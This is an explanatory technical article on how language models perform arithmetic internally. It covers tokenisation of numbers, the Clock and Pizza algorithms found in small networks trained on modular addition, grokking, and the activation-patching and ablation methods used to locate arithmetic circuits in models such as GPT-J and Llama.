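# Explaining how a language model does arithmetic: the methods, the results and what they show about what it knows

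## How a language model produces the answer to a sum

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A program picks one piece, appends it and runs the network again. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT produce their answers this way. Their makers train the networks on very large collections of text, and arithmetic is one of the abilities the networks learn. A good model continues "36+59=" with "95", although no programmer put an adding routine into it. Since about 2023, researchers have been examining the internal computations of such networks to find out how they add.

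### From the prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. One example is Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A tokeniser first splits the prompt "36+59=" into four tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes: "36", "+", "59" and "=". Each token has an index in a fixed vocabulary, and the network uses the index to look up the token's embedding, a learned vector of several thousand numbers. The index doesn't encode that thirty-six is one more than thirty-five, or that the numeral ends in a 6, so any such information in the embedding comes from training.

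From here on the network keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. The Bau Lab, a research group, credits the idea in its course notes to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the update at position *i* and layer *l* as

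$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

where *h* is the vector, *a* the contribution of the layer's attention and *m* the contribution of its feed-forward block, or MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). Since layers only ever add, something written into the vector early on stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head weighs different positions and copies part of the information there to the current one. GPT-J, an older open model with six billion weights that is used in much of this research, has 28 layers with 16 heads each, or 448 heads in total. A head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones, so the vector at "36" never receives information about "59". The network can first combine the two numbers at "59", and the answer has to be ready at "=", because the network predicts the next token from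 the vector at the last position.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the vector, puts the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector of its own to the stream, scaled by what came out. For GPT-J the whole block is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sigma(xW_{\rm up})\,W_{\rm down}$$

Each column of the MLP's first matrix determines what one neuron responds to, and the matching row of the second determines what that neuron adds to the output. In Llama's MLP, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input, which makes single neurons harder to interpret. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore did most of their detailed analysis on GPT-J, although it is much worse at addition than Llama.

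After the last layer the network turns the vector at "=" into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores *z* into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

To answer 36+59 correctly, a language model must score "95" higher than every other possible next token, such as "94", "96", "105" or "the". A single run of the model, from input text to a prediction of the next token, is called a forward pass.

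### Tokens and digits

The task depends on how the tokeniser splits numbers. Llama 3.1 8B represents every number from 0 to 999 as a single token. GPT-J does so from 0 to 361, provided a space comes before the number, and Pythia-6.9B, another open model, does so from 0 to 557. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only sums of two numbers between 0 and 99 so that every answer would be one token in all three models. On the 10,000 possible sums, Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

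Google's Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits, so the same prompt is six tokens long and the answer takes two forward passes, one for "9" and one for "5". The 9 is 3 plus 5 plus the 1 carried from 6+9, so the network has to work out the carry before it writes the units digit. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) points out that Gemma and Mistral write the leading digit first, while a Llama 3 model must produce every digit of a three-digit result in one step.

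Models can do short sums well under either scheme. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) measured simple addition in models without special training in arithmetic. Llama 3 scored 100% in both its 8B and 70B sizes, OLMo 2 7B scored 99%, and Gemma 2 9B, which reads numbers digit by digit, scored 98.5%. But the scheme affects what a researcher can conclude. If a Gemma model handles units and tens separately, the tokeniser alone may explain it. The same finding in Llama would be more surprising, because Llama receives "36" and "37" as two unrelated tokens.

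The multi-digit scheme is more complicated for numbers longer than three digits, because Llama 3.1 8B splits them into groups of three starting from the left (*IGC*, 2025). It reads 1234 as "123" and "4", and 98765 as "987" and "65". The "123" then stands for 1,230 and the "987" for 98,700, so the network has to work out the length of each number before it can line up the digits. *Tokenization counts* (2024) put commas into the numbers to force the grouping to start from the right, so that 1,234 and 98,765 both end in a token for the last three digits. Accuracy on the test sums rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for that of GPT-4. Since the sums and the models' weights were unchanged, a large share of the errors made without commas came from how the numbers were tokenized.

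Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen use single digits, while the newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models use tokens of one to three digits. An explanation of how one model family does addition may therefore need changes before it fits another.

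### Mental arithmetic, written working and calculators

A model can reach "95" in three ways. In mental arithmetic, it calculates inside its forward passes and writes only the answer. This still counts as mental arithmetic if the answer is several tokens long, even though each token becomes input for the next pass. With written working, the model first produces text such as "6+9=15, carry the 1", and later passes use those intermediate results as input. The network then doesn't have to hold them internally, and it can take more steps by writing more text, whereas a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers. With a tool, the model writes a line of code, an ordinary computer adds the numbers, and the model copies out the result.

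In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and write only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually ran a short Python script. It still made some mistakes, either by failing to use the tool or by copying its output wrongly, and the copying mistakes were not errors in addition.

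A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of mental arithmetic unless the tester has ruled out other ways of getting it. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by sanand0, tested 67 models on multiplying pairs of numbers, up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of their attempts right. A perfect score alone doesn't show whether a model did the multiplication mentally or worked through it in text. Many recent models write out reasoning that the user never sees, so an instruction to give only the answer may not prevent them from writing out the steps.

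Engineers can also build a calculator into the network itself, as *IGC* proposes. The model then does the sum internally, but it follows a procedure that people designed. The puzzle is how a model does sums without a procedure designed for it.

### In what sense nobody knows how it works

Anyone can download an open model's weights and record every multiplication in a forward pass. But this record doesn't explain how the model produces its answer without a higher-level description of what the model's parts do, such as "these components work out the last digit".

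During training, a program shows the network some text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts all the weights slightly so that the right token would have scored higher. Where the text contains "36+59=95", the adjustment makes "95" more likely after "36+59=". Repeated over an enormous amount of text, this produces weights that tend to give right answers, but nothing in the process specifies how they should do so. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models "learn their own strategies to solve problems", and those strategies are opaque even to the developers. Anthropic's interpretability team writes of language models on the front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally."

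Models can now answer questions much harder than sums like 36+59. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the same date as its *Safety overview* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, Subramani described testing it on 24 chained questions, with instructions to answer immediately. One asked which chemical element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 30%. When the question identified Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra was right in 70% of 50 attempts and Sol in none. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of these attempts.

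These were informal tests with questions Subramani wrote, but the gap between the two models is too wide to put down to chance. OpenAI says the newer model does better because it is more intelligent. Subramani objects that this explains nothing, since some specific mechanism must allow the extra hidden steps, and suspects looping, in which the network sends its vectors through the same layers more than once within a forward pass. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. Outsiders are therefore still guessing at the architecture of one of the strongest models of late 2026, and are far from knowing what it computes.

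### What the procedure could be

One possibility is that the model looks up sums in a memorised table. For numbers from 0 to 99, the table would need 10,000 entries, or 5,050 if 36+59 and 59+36 share one. For 0 to 999, it would need a million. A model with billions of weights could easily store the smaller table and could plausibly store the larger one, but it would have to learn the entries from its training text. Small sums are common in text, while 738+164 may seldom appear together with its answer. Each further digit also multiplies the size of the table by a hundred, so ten-digit numbers would need 10<sup>20</sup> entries, far more than any training text could supply. A table might therefore account for the two-digit sums in most experiments, but it can't explain addition in general.

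The school method adds the numbers column by column from the right and carries a 1 whenever a column exceeds 9. For 36+59, 6+9=15, so you write 5 and carry 1, and then 3+5+1=9, which gives 95. The method needs only the hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. But it suits a transformer badly. A network that receives "36" as one token would first have to recover the 3 and the 6. Each column depends on the carry from the column to its right, so the network would have to work through the columns in successive layers. A model that writes digits from the left would also have to output the leftmost digit first, although the method computes it last. None of this is impossible for a model with 28 layers adding two columns, so these difficulties are only a reason to doubt that it uses the school method.

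GPT-J gets 80.5% of the 10,000 two-digit sums right and 1,950 wrong. A complete table of answers, or the school method followed correctly, would get none wrong. GPT-J therefore has an incomplete table, uses a faulty version of the method, or does something else.

"Something else" covers many possible methods. Training doesn't favor a procedure because people find it natural, and a network that works on vectors may easily perform operations that nobody would try on paper. It could also run several partial methods in parallel and combine their results, as Anthropic reports for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The candidate methods can also overlap. The school method includes a small table, and a network might store the most common sums and calculate the rest.

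Correct answers don't show how the model got them, because a table of answers and the school method give the same result for every sum. Patterns in the errors help a little. To learn more, researchers have to examine what the network does between processing "=" and producing "95".

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a model computes its answers. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes it as reverse-engineering the algorithms that a model's parameters are hypothesized to encode. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, coined the term to distinguish this work from methods that show which parts of an input affected an output but not the steps in between. Researchers in the field look for features, which are properties that the network represents internally, such as "ends in 6", and for circuits, which are subsets of the network's components that together perform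 a task. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that an explanation must cover both how the network represents a number and what later components do with that representation. In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* still described a unified account of arithmetic as an open problem.

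## The nearest thing to a full explanation: modular addition in a small network

Researchers have explained addition much more fully in small networks trained only to add than in any language model. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) set the standard in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, where they explained how a one-layer transformer they had trained adds modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 113 plus 37. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, much as the hours repeat on a clock.

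### A network that learns late

The network has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and its residual stream is 128 numbers wide. Its input is three tokens, one for each number and one for the equals sign. The numbers range from 0 to 112, so there are 113×113, or 12,769, possible addition problems. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing.

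The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had memorised the answers. Training ran for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set), and after about 10,000, accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to almost 100%. Power and colleagues, who first reported this delayed generalisation in 2022, called it grokking. Memorising the training sums wouldn't give the network the answers to the others, so by the end it must have contained some procedure for adding.

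### Addition as rotation

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found starts by turning each number into an angle. Researchers now call it the Clock algorithm. For a modulus *p*, pick a whole number *k*, the frequency, and let

$$w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The number *a* then sits on a circle at the angle *wa*. Adding *p* to a number leads back to the same point, so numbers with the same remainder have the same angle. With a modulus of 113, for example, 150 and 37 have the same angle. The network represents the point by its two coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Such a pair is a Fourier feature, and here it comes directly from the embedding table.

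To add two numbers, add their angles. The network has only the coordinates, though, so it needs the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

These give the coordinates of the point for *a*+*b*. The network then scores every candidate answer *c* by how close it lies to that point:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

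The score is highest, at 1, for the right answer. For each candidate, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants that the network can store in its output weights, so this step is a weighted sum. Computing the identities above is harder for a network because it requires multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input.

For 7+8 modulo 10 with *k*=1, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their cosines are −0.31 and 0.31, and both sines are −0.95. The first identity gives (−0.31)(0.31) − (−0.95)(−0.95), which is −1, and the second gives 0. The point with those coordinates is at 180 degrees, the position of 5. Adding the angles directly gives the same result, since 252+288 is 540, or one full turn plus 180 degrees.

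The right answer scores 1, but 4 and 6 are only 36 degrees away and still score 0.81. With a lead that small, slight inaccuracies in the weights could produce a wrong answer. A second circle with three times the frequency widens it. There each step is 108 degrees, so 4 and 6 lie far from 5. The network adds the scores from the two circles:

| Candidate answer | Score at *k*=1 | Score at *k*=3 | Total |
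|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 and 8 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 9 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The lead grows from 0.19 to 1.50. The second circle has different near misses, 2 and 8, but they score badly on the first circle.

Modulo 113, wrong answers can come closer to tying with the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, so a third frequency, 52, is needed to lower its score.

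### The evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first looked for these waves in the weights. A Fourier transform breaks a sequence of numbers into waves, and for a modulus of 113 there are 56 possible frequencies. Only six of them had much strength in the embedding table, and the later parts of the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines at these five frequencies, and those ten waves reproduced the weights with an error below 0.55% of their size.

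The activations, the values that the network computes for a given input, also fitted the explanation. The neurons' combined activity along each of the ten directions that the output weights use matched the cosine or sine of *w*(*a*+*b*), which explained 93% to 98% of the variance. The network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 sums, about 1.4 million in all. The formula for the score accounted for 95% of their variance with five adjustable coefficients, one for each frequency.

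Some of the multiplication happens in the attention heads. In two of the four, the share of attention that "=" gives to the first number rises and falls in a wave as the inputs change. Each of these heads multiplies the coordinates it copies by this share, giving a product of two waves. The other two heads mainly strengthen the waves already present.

A network can contain a pattern without using it, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed parts of the computation and measured the effect on the loss. The loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits had been making the network's predictions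 worse. When they instead removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed; one network used 2, 9, 19 and 31.

Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues follow its growth. They tested saved copies of the network with only the five frequencies kept, or with only those five removed. For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised the training sums and didn't use the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 its answers to the training sums depended on them more and more, but its results on unseen sums stayed poor. Then, up to about epoch 14,000, the memorised answers disappeared and performance on unseen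 sums jumped. The cause was probably weight decay, which constantly shrinks all weights during training, because the Clock algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised table. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint never generalised. For thousands of epochs, then, the network held both a table and an algorithm, and its test accuracy didn't reveal the algorithm. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have tracked a mechanism's formation most completely.

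### The Pizza algorithm

The same task has another solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks modulo 59 and fixed the attention in some of them so that "=" always attended equally to both numbers. Constant attention can add the coordinates of two points but can't multiply them, yet the networks with fixed attention still learned modular addition perfectly.

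They work with the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here *E* stands for a number's pair of coordinates. For 7+8 modulo 10, the midpoint of 252 and 288 degrees is at 270 degrees. Twice 270 is 540, which is again the same angle as 180 degrees and gives the answer 5. The midpoint for 2+3 is at 90 degrees, on the other side of the centre, and twice 90 is also 180. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

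The MLP then has to double the angle. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLU, the function these neurons apply, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The score for candidate *c* becomes

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The first factor, which the Clock algorithm lacks, is a weakness. If the two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is its centre and every candidate answer scores zero. Modulo 10, this happens for both 0+5 and 1+6, although one answer is 5 and the other is 7. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite still produce weak scores. Using several frequencies also helps, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. A constant-attention network got 32.8%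 of the sums right with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues also used the extra factor to test which formula a network followed. In a constant-attention network reduced to one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. As they gradually changed the attention from constant to ordinary, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues did not determine how those networks add.

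### How the neurons double an angle

Nanda's and Zhong's teams had both shown what the MLP's neurons receive and what they produce, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for constant-attention networks that add modulo 59.

They found that nearly every neuron works at one main frequency. It responds to midpoints in a certain range of directions, set by an angle φ, and adds a wave to the logits that is shifted by 2φ. The angles of the different neurons are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore close to integrating over all values of φ:

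$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

On the left, the ReLU term is how strongly a neuron responds, and the cosine after it is what the neuron contributes to candidate *c*. The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, as in the textbook method of estimating an area. Adding the rectangles approximately doubles the angle, which no single neuron does. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, 512 neurons covered four main frequencies, and the estimate was off by 3% to 5%.

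The explanation fits most of these networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151, and in 100 of them each neuron had the same main frequency going in as coming out. In 78 of those 100, the doubling of φ held closely at all main frequencies.

Constant attention should produce Pizza scores, but they also found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in their main network's logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. The Clock formula fits better because each neuron also responds, more weakly, at twice its main frequency. Numbers that are opposite on the main circle coincide on the circle for the doubled frequency, so the weaker response contributes most where the main one fails. This complicates the division into Clocks and Pizzas, because a network can calculate by the Pizza method and still produce scores that look like a Clock's.

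### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders on division by smaller numbers. For example, 7+8 is odd and divisible by 5, and 5 is the only digit from 0 to 9 that is both. The theorem needs a modulus that splits into suitable factors, and 59 and 113 are prime. But a neuron that responds to one part of a wave still singles out a group of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Only the right answer belongs to the group at every frequency. In the table above, 2 and 8 are excluded on the first circle, and 4 and 6 on the second.

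The comparison yields a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose that it uses *m* frequencies chosen at random for a modulus *n*. McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer then leads every other by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For a modulus of 113, four frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance of a lead above a tenth of the maximum score, and Nanda and colleagues found about that many. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so much larger moduli should need just a few more frequencies. The networks that McCracken and colleagues trained followed this pattern, with one exception they could not explain. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embeddings learn every available frequency, but adding either a layer or an embedding table cuts the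 number to a handful.

That description fits many networks partly because it omits the details on which Clock and Pizza differ. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) returned to those details in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They took one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and examined the input to the MLP neurons at a given frequency. Both networks showed the same disc of midpoints, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. Zhong and colleagues had defined a Clock as a network in which attention adds the angles before the MLP begins, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that such networks don't arise in practice.

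If they are right, attention plays a smaller part in the multiplication than Nanda and colleagues claimed. Nanda and colleagues' evidence about the frequencies and the scores still holds, because a Pizza network with the correction that Yip and colleagues found produces nearly the same scores. But the account of where the network adds the angles has changed, nearly three years after the first explanation of a one-layer network.

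In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler network, without attention, that adds modulo 23. They calculated the total its neurons give each possible answer in the ideal case where their angles are perfectly spread. For 3+8, the right answer, 11, gets 10.5 units. The doubles of the two inputs, 6 and 16, get 4.75 each, and every other answer gets −1. Their proof replaces ReLU with squaring, so they tested replacements for ReLU in a trained network. It kept perfect accuracy with squares or absolute values and fell to chance with cubes.

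He and colleagues also studied why a neuron ends up with a particular frequency. Its random starting weights contain every frequency, and the one that starts largest and has the best match between input and output angles grows fastest until it dominates. This would explain why networks with different starting weights use different frequencies. It doesn't explain why training produces waves, because the analysis describes the weights as waves from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes this objection and tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data.

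The adding circuit can also be part of a larger circuit. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sums modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers, such as *c*+3 after *c*=1. Attention fetches the letter's value, and the same MLP adds the numbers whether they were given directly or as letters. On its own, this adding circuit got 99.94% of all number pairs right.

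### What a language model lacks

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied does only modular addition. Its performance improved when they deleted everything outside five frequencies, and they could treat this as confirmation of their explanation because the deleted parts had no other purpose. In a language model, the heads and neurons used for addition also help to produce French sentences and computer code, so a part that looks like noise during addition may be essential for another task.

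They could also test every input to the small network. A researcher can run all 10,000 two-digit sums through GPT-J, but people also write sums in words, inside stories or as lines in a spreadsheet, and no list covers all those cases. The small network makes practically no errors, whereas GPT-J often gets even the plain sums wrong, so an explanation of GPT-J has to account for its errors as well as its successes.

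The small network is easier to study than a large language model. Its dimensions imply fewer than 230,000 weights, while GPT-J has six billion. Because it has only one layer, information can take few routes from the numbers to the answer, whereas GPT-J's 28 layers allow many more. Yip and colleagues trained each of their 151 networks in about 12 minutes on a single graphics processor, so they could check whether a finding depended on chance. Training a large language model 151 times is not feasible. Even the small network took Nanda and colleagues a lot of manual work, and they thought larger models would require automated methods.

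The task also makes the network easier to explain. Modular addition wraps around, as a circle does, but ordinary addition doesn't. On a circle of ten numbers, 95 and 5 are the same point, so a language model doing ordinary addition also needs a way to represent how large a number is.

Despite these differences, Kantamneni and Tegmark applied the Clock account to GPT-J. It is uncertain how far the account extends to other language models. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, looked for directions in the residual stream where swapping in values from another calculation also swaps in its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions that best matched Fourier features produced 84% of the full effect. In Gemma 4 12B, a newer Google model, they produced only 23%, so most of what determines its answers lies outside the Fourier features that account for nearly everything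 in the small network.

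## Locating the parts that matter: patching, ablation and rule-of-thumb neurons

GPT-J has 448 attention heads and about 459,000 MLP neurons, but only some of them matter when it adds two numbers. Researchers find these by changing one component at a time and measuring how the answer changes. They then disable the components that had little effect and check whether the model can still add. The remaining components make up the arithmetic circuit.

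### Patching one component at a time

The usual method is activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the one from a different prompt. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, brought it to arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, then used it to search four models down to the level of single neurons. Their running example is "226-68=", with the answer 158. The second prompt, the counterfactual, can be "21+17=", with the answer 38. One patch takes four steps:

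1. Run the model on "21+17=" and store the output of every attention head and MLP at every position.
2. Run it on "226-68=" and record the probabilities of "158" and "38".
3. Run it on "226-68=" again, but replace one output, such as that of the MLP in layer 20 at "=", with the stored one.
4. Record the two probabilities again.

If the component matters, "158" becomes less likely and "38" more likely. The effect measure averages how many times likelier "38" has become and how many times less likely "158" has become. It then subtracts 1, so that a patch without any effect scores 0:

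$$E = \frac12\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right)-1$$

Here *r* is 158, *r*′ is 38, *P* is a probability before the patch and *P*\* is the same probability after it. In an invented example, the patch lowers the probability of "158" from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises that of "38" from 0.001 to 0.004. The first ratio is then 4, the second is 1.5, and *E* is 1.75. Most of that score comes from "38", which is still very unlikely. This could distort the ranking of components, but Nikankin and colleagues found that the same components ranked highest when they measured logits instead of probabilities.

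The two prompts in such an experiment need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. Each answer should also be a single token, so that it has a single probability. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used only numbers that the tokeniser does not split. The first LLaMA model splits numbers into digits, so Stolfo and colleagues could test it only on problems with one-digit answers. Most of what follows is therefore about models that represent "226" as a single token.

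The counterfactual prompt determines which information a patch can detect. "21+17=" and "226-68=" have different numbers and different operators, so a component that carries either number or the operator can score highly. Stolfo and colleagues changed only the numbers in one experiment and only the operator in another, which separates the effect of the numbers from that of the operator.

Nikankin and colleagues also used only prompts that the model answers correctly. This excludes few prompts for Llama 3 8B, which got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right with numbers up to 300. It excludes most prompts for GPT-J, which got 23% and 9% right, and for Pythia-6.9B, which got 30% and 4%. (GPT-J's 80.5% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test was for numbers below 100, with extra instructions in the prompt.) A circuit for subtraction in Pythia therefore describes only the 4% of cases where the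 model succeeds. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead score the answers that the model gives, right or wrong. They argue that scoring the correct answer finds the circuit that would produce it, which may not be the one the model uses.

Worked examples in the prompt raise accuracy but also involve other components of the model. Stolfo and colleagues gave two examples before each question, while Nikankin and colleagues gave none, to keep out components that have no direct part in the calculation. Their caution seems justified, because Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models* that consistent formatting of the examples influences models more than their correctness.

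Patching every neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs for each prompt, so attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the difference in each neuron's activity between the two prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activity. The estimate can be wrong where the output's response to the activity is far from linear. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) therefore used it only to shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer, then patched those one by one and kept the best 200.

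### Keeping the circuit and disabling the rest

Patching shows that a component matters, but not that the high-scoring components are enough to do the task. To test this, researchers leave the proposed circuit intact and ablate everything else, setting each of the other outputs to zero or to its average over many prompts. A component may never normally output zero, so later layers can fail because their input is strange rather than because they lack information. Using the average avoids this, but it preserves whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the information that the next token should be a number. A circuit found with averages can therefore omit the parts that recognise the task.

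Nikankin and colleagues used averages and measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that survives. They first compute the normalised logit, NL, which is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. For a circuit *c* and the full model *M*, faithfulness is

$$F(c)=\frac{NL(c)-NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M)-NL(\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ means that everything is ablated. NL(*M*) is 1, because they use only prompts that the model gets right. If NL(∅) were 0.40 and NL(*c*) were 0.976, faithfulness would be 0.576/0.60, or 0.96.

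A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 can get fewer than 96% of the sums right. If the correct answer, "158", has a logit of 19.5 and "157" has 20, the normalised logit is 0.975, yet the model answers 157. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness more strictly, as the share of the full model's correctly answered prompts that the circuit also answers correctly. Numbers from the two papers are therefore not comparable. A later section discusses whether high faithfulness is enough under either definition.

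In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues' circuit reached an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four operators. It used six of the model's 1,024 attention heads for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication. All four operators share three heads, which at "=" attend to the first number, the operator and the second number respectively. But the circuit at this stage contains every MLP in the model, so this result narrows down only which attention heads matter.

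### Attention brings the numbers, MLPs produce the answer

In 2023, Stolfo and colleagues had already roughly located the parts of GPT-J that matter for arithmetic. Patching had large effects in four places: the first MLP at each of the two numbers, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last position, and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last position. This suggests that attention carries the numbers to the end of the prompt and the later MLPs turn them into an answer.

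Changing the numbers usually changes the answer too, so a large effect alone can't show whether a component carries the numbers or the answer. To separate the two, they also used pairs with the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. A component that carries the numbers should still have an effect on these pairs, while one that carries the answer should have little. The attention layers still had an effect, and the late MLPs had little. At the last position, the MLPs in the second half of GPT-J accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale) when the answers differed, but only 4.4% when they were the same. Three other models showed similar drops, from between 33% and 44% to below 8%.

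The late MLPs also mattered much less in tasks without calculation. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt and 4.2% when it recalled facts such as which country has Paris as its capital. In layer 19, half of the 400 most important units for sums in digits were also among the top 400 for sums in words. The overlap with factual recall was about 10%, as expected by chance.

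Later experiments on Llama 3 8B confirmed this layout and made it more precise. Mamidanna and colleagues removed as much communication between positions as they could while the model still solved sums such as A+B+C. For the first 15 layers, they replaced the vector at each position with an average over prompts that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. They then let the last position read from the others only in layers 15 and 16 (counting from 0). The model still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that it could solve before, and 85.4% of the two-number sums. They could remove 59 of the 64 heads in those two layers and keep 95.5% accuracy. The important heads included the two that Nikankin and colleagues had found reading the first and the second number.

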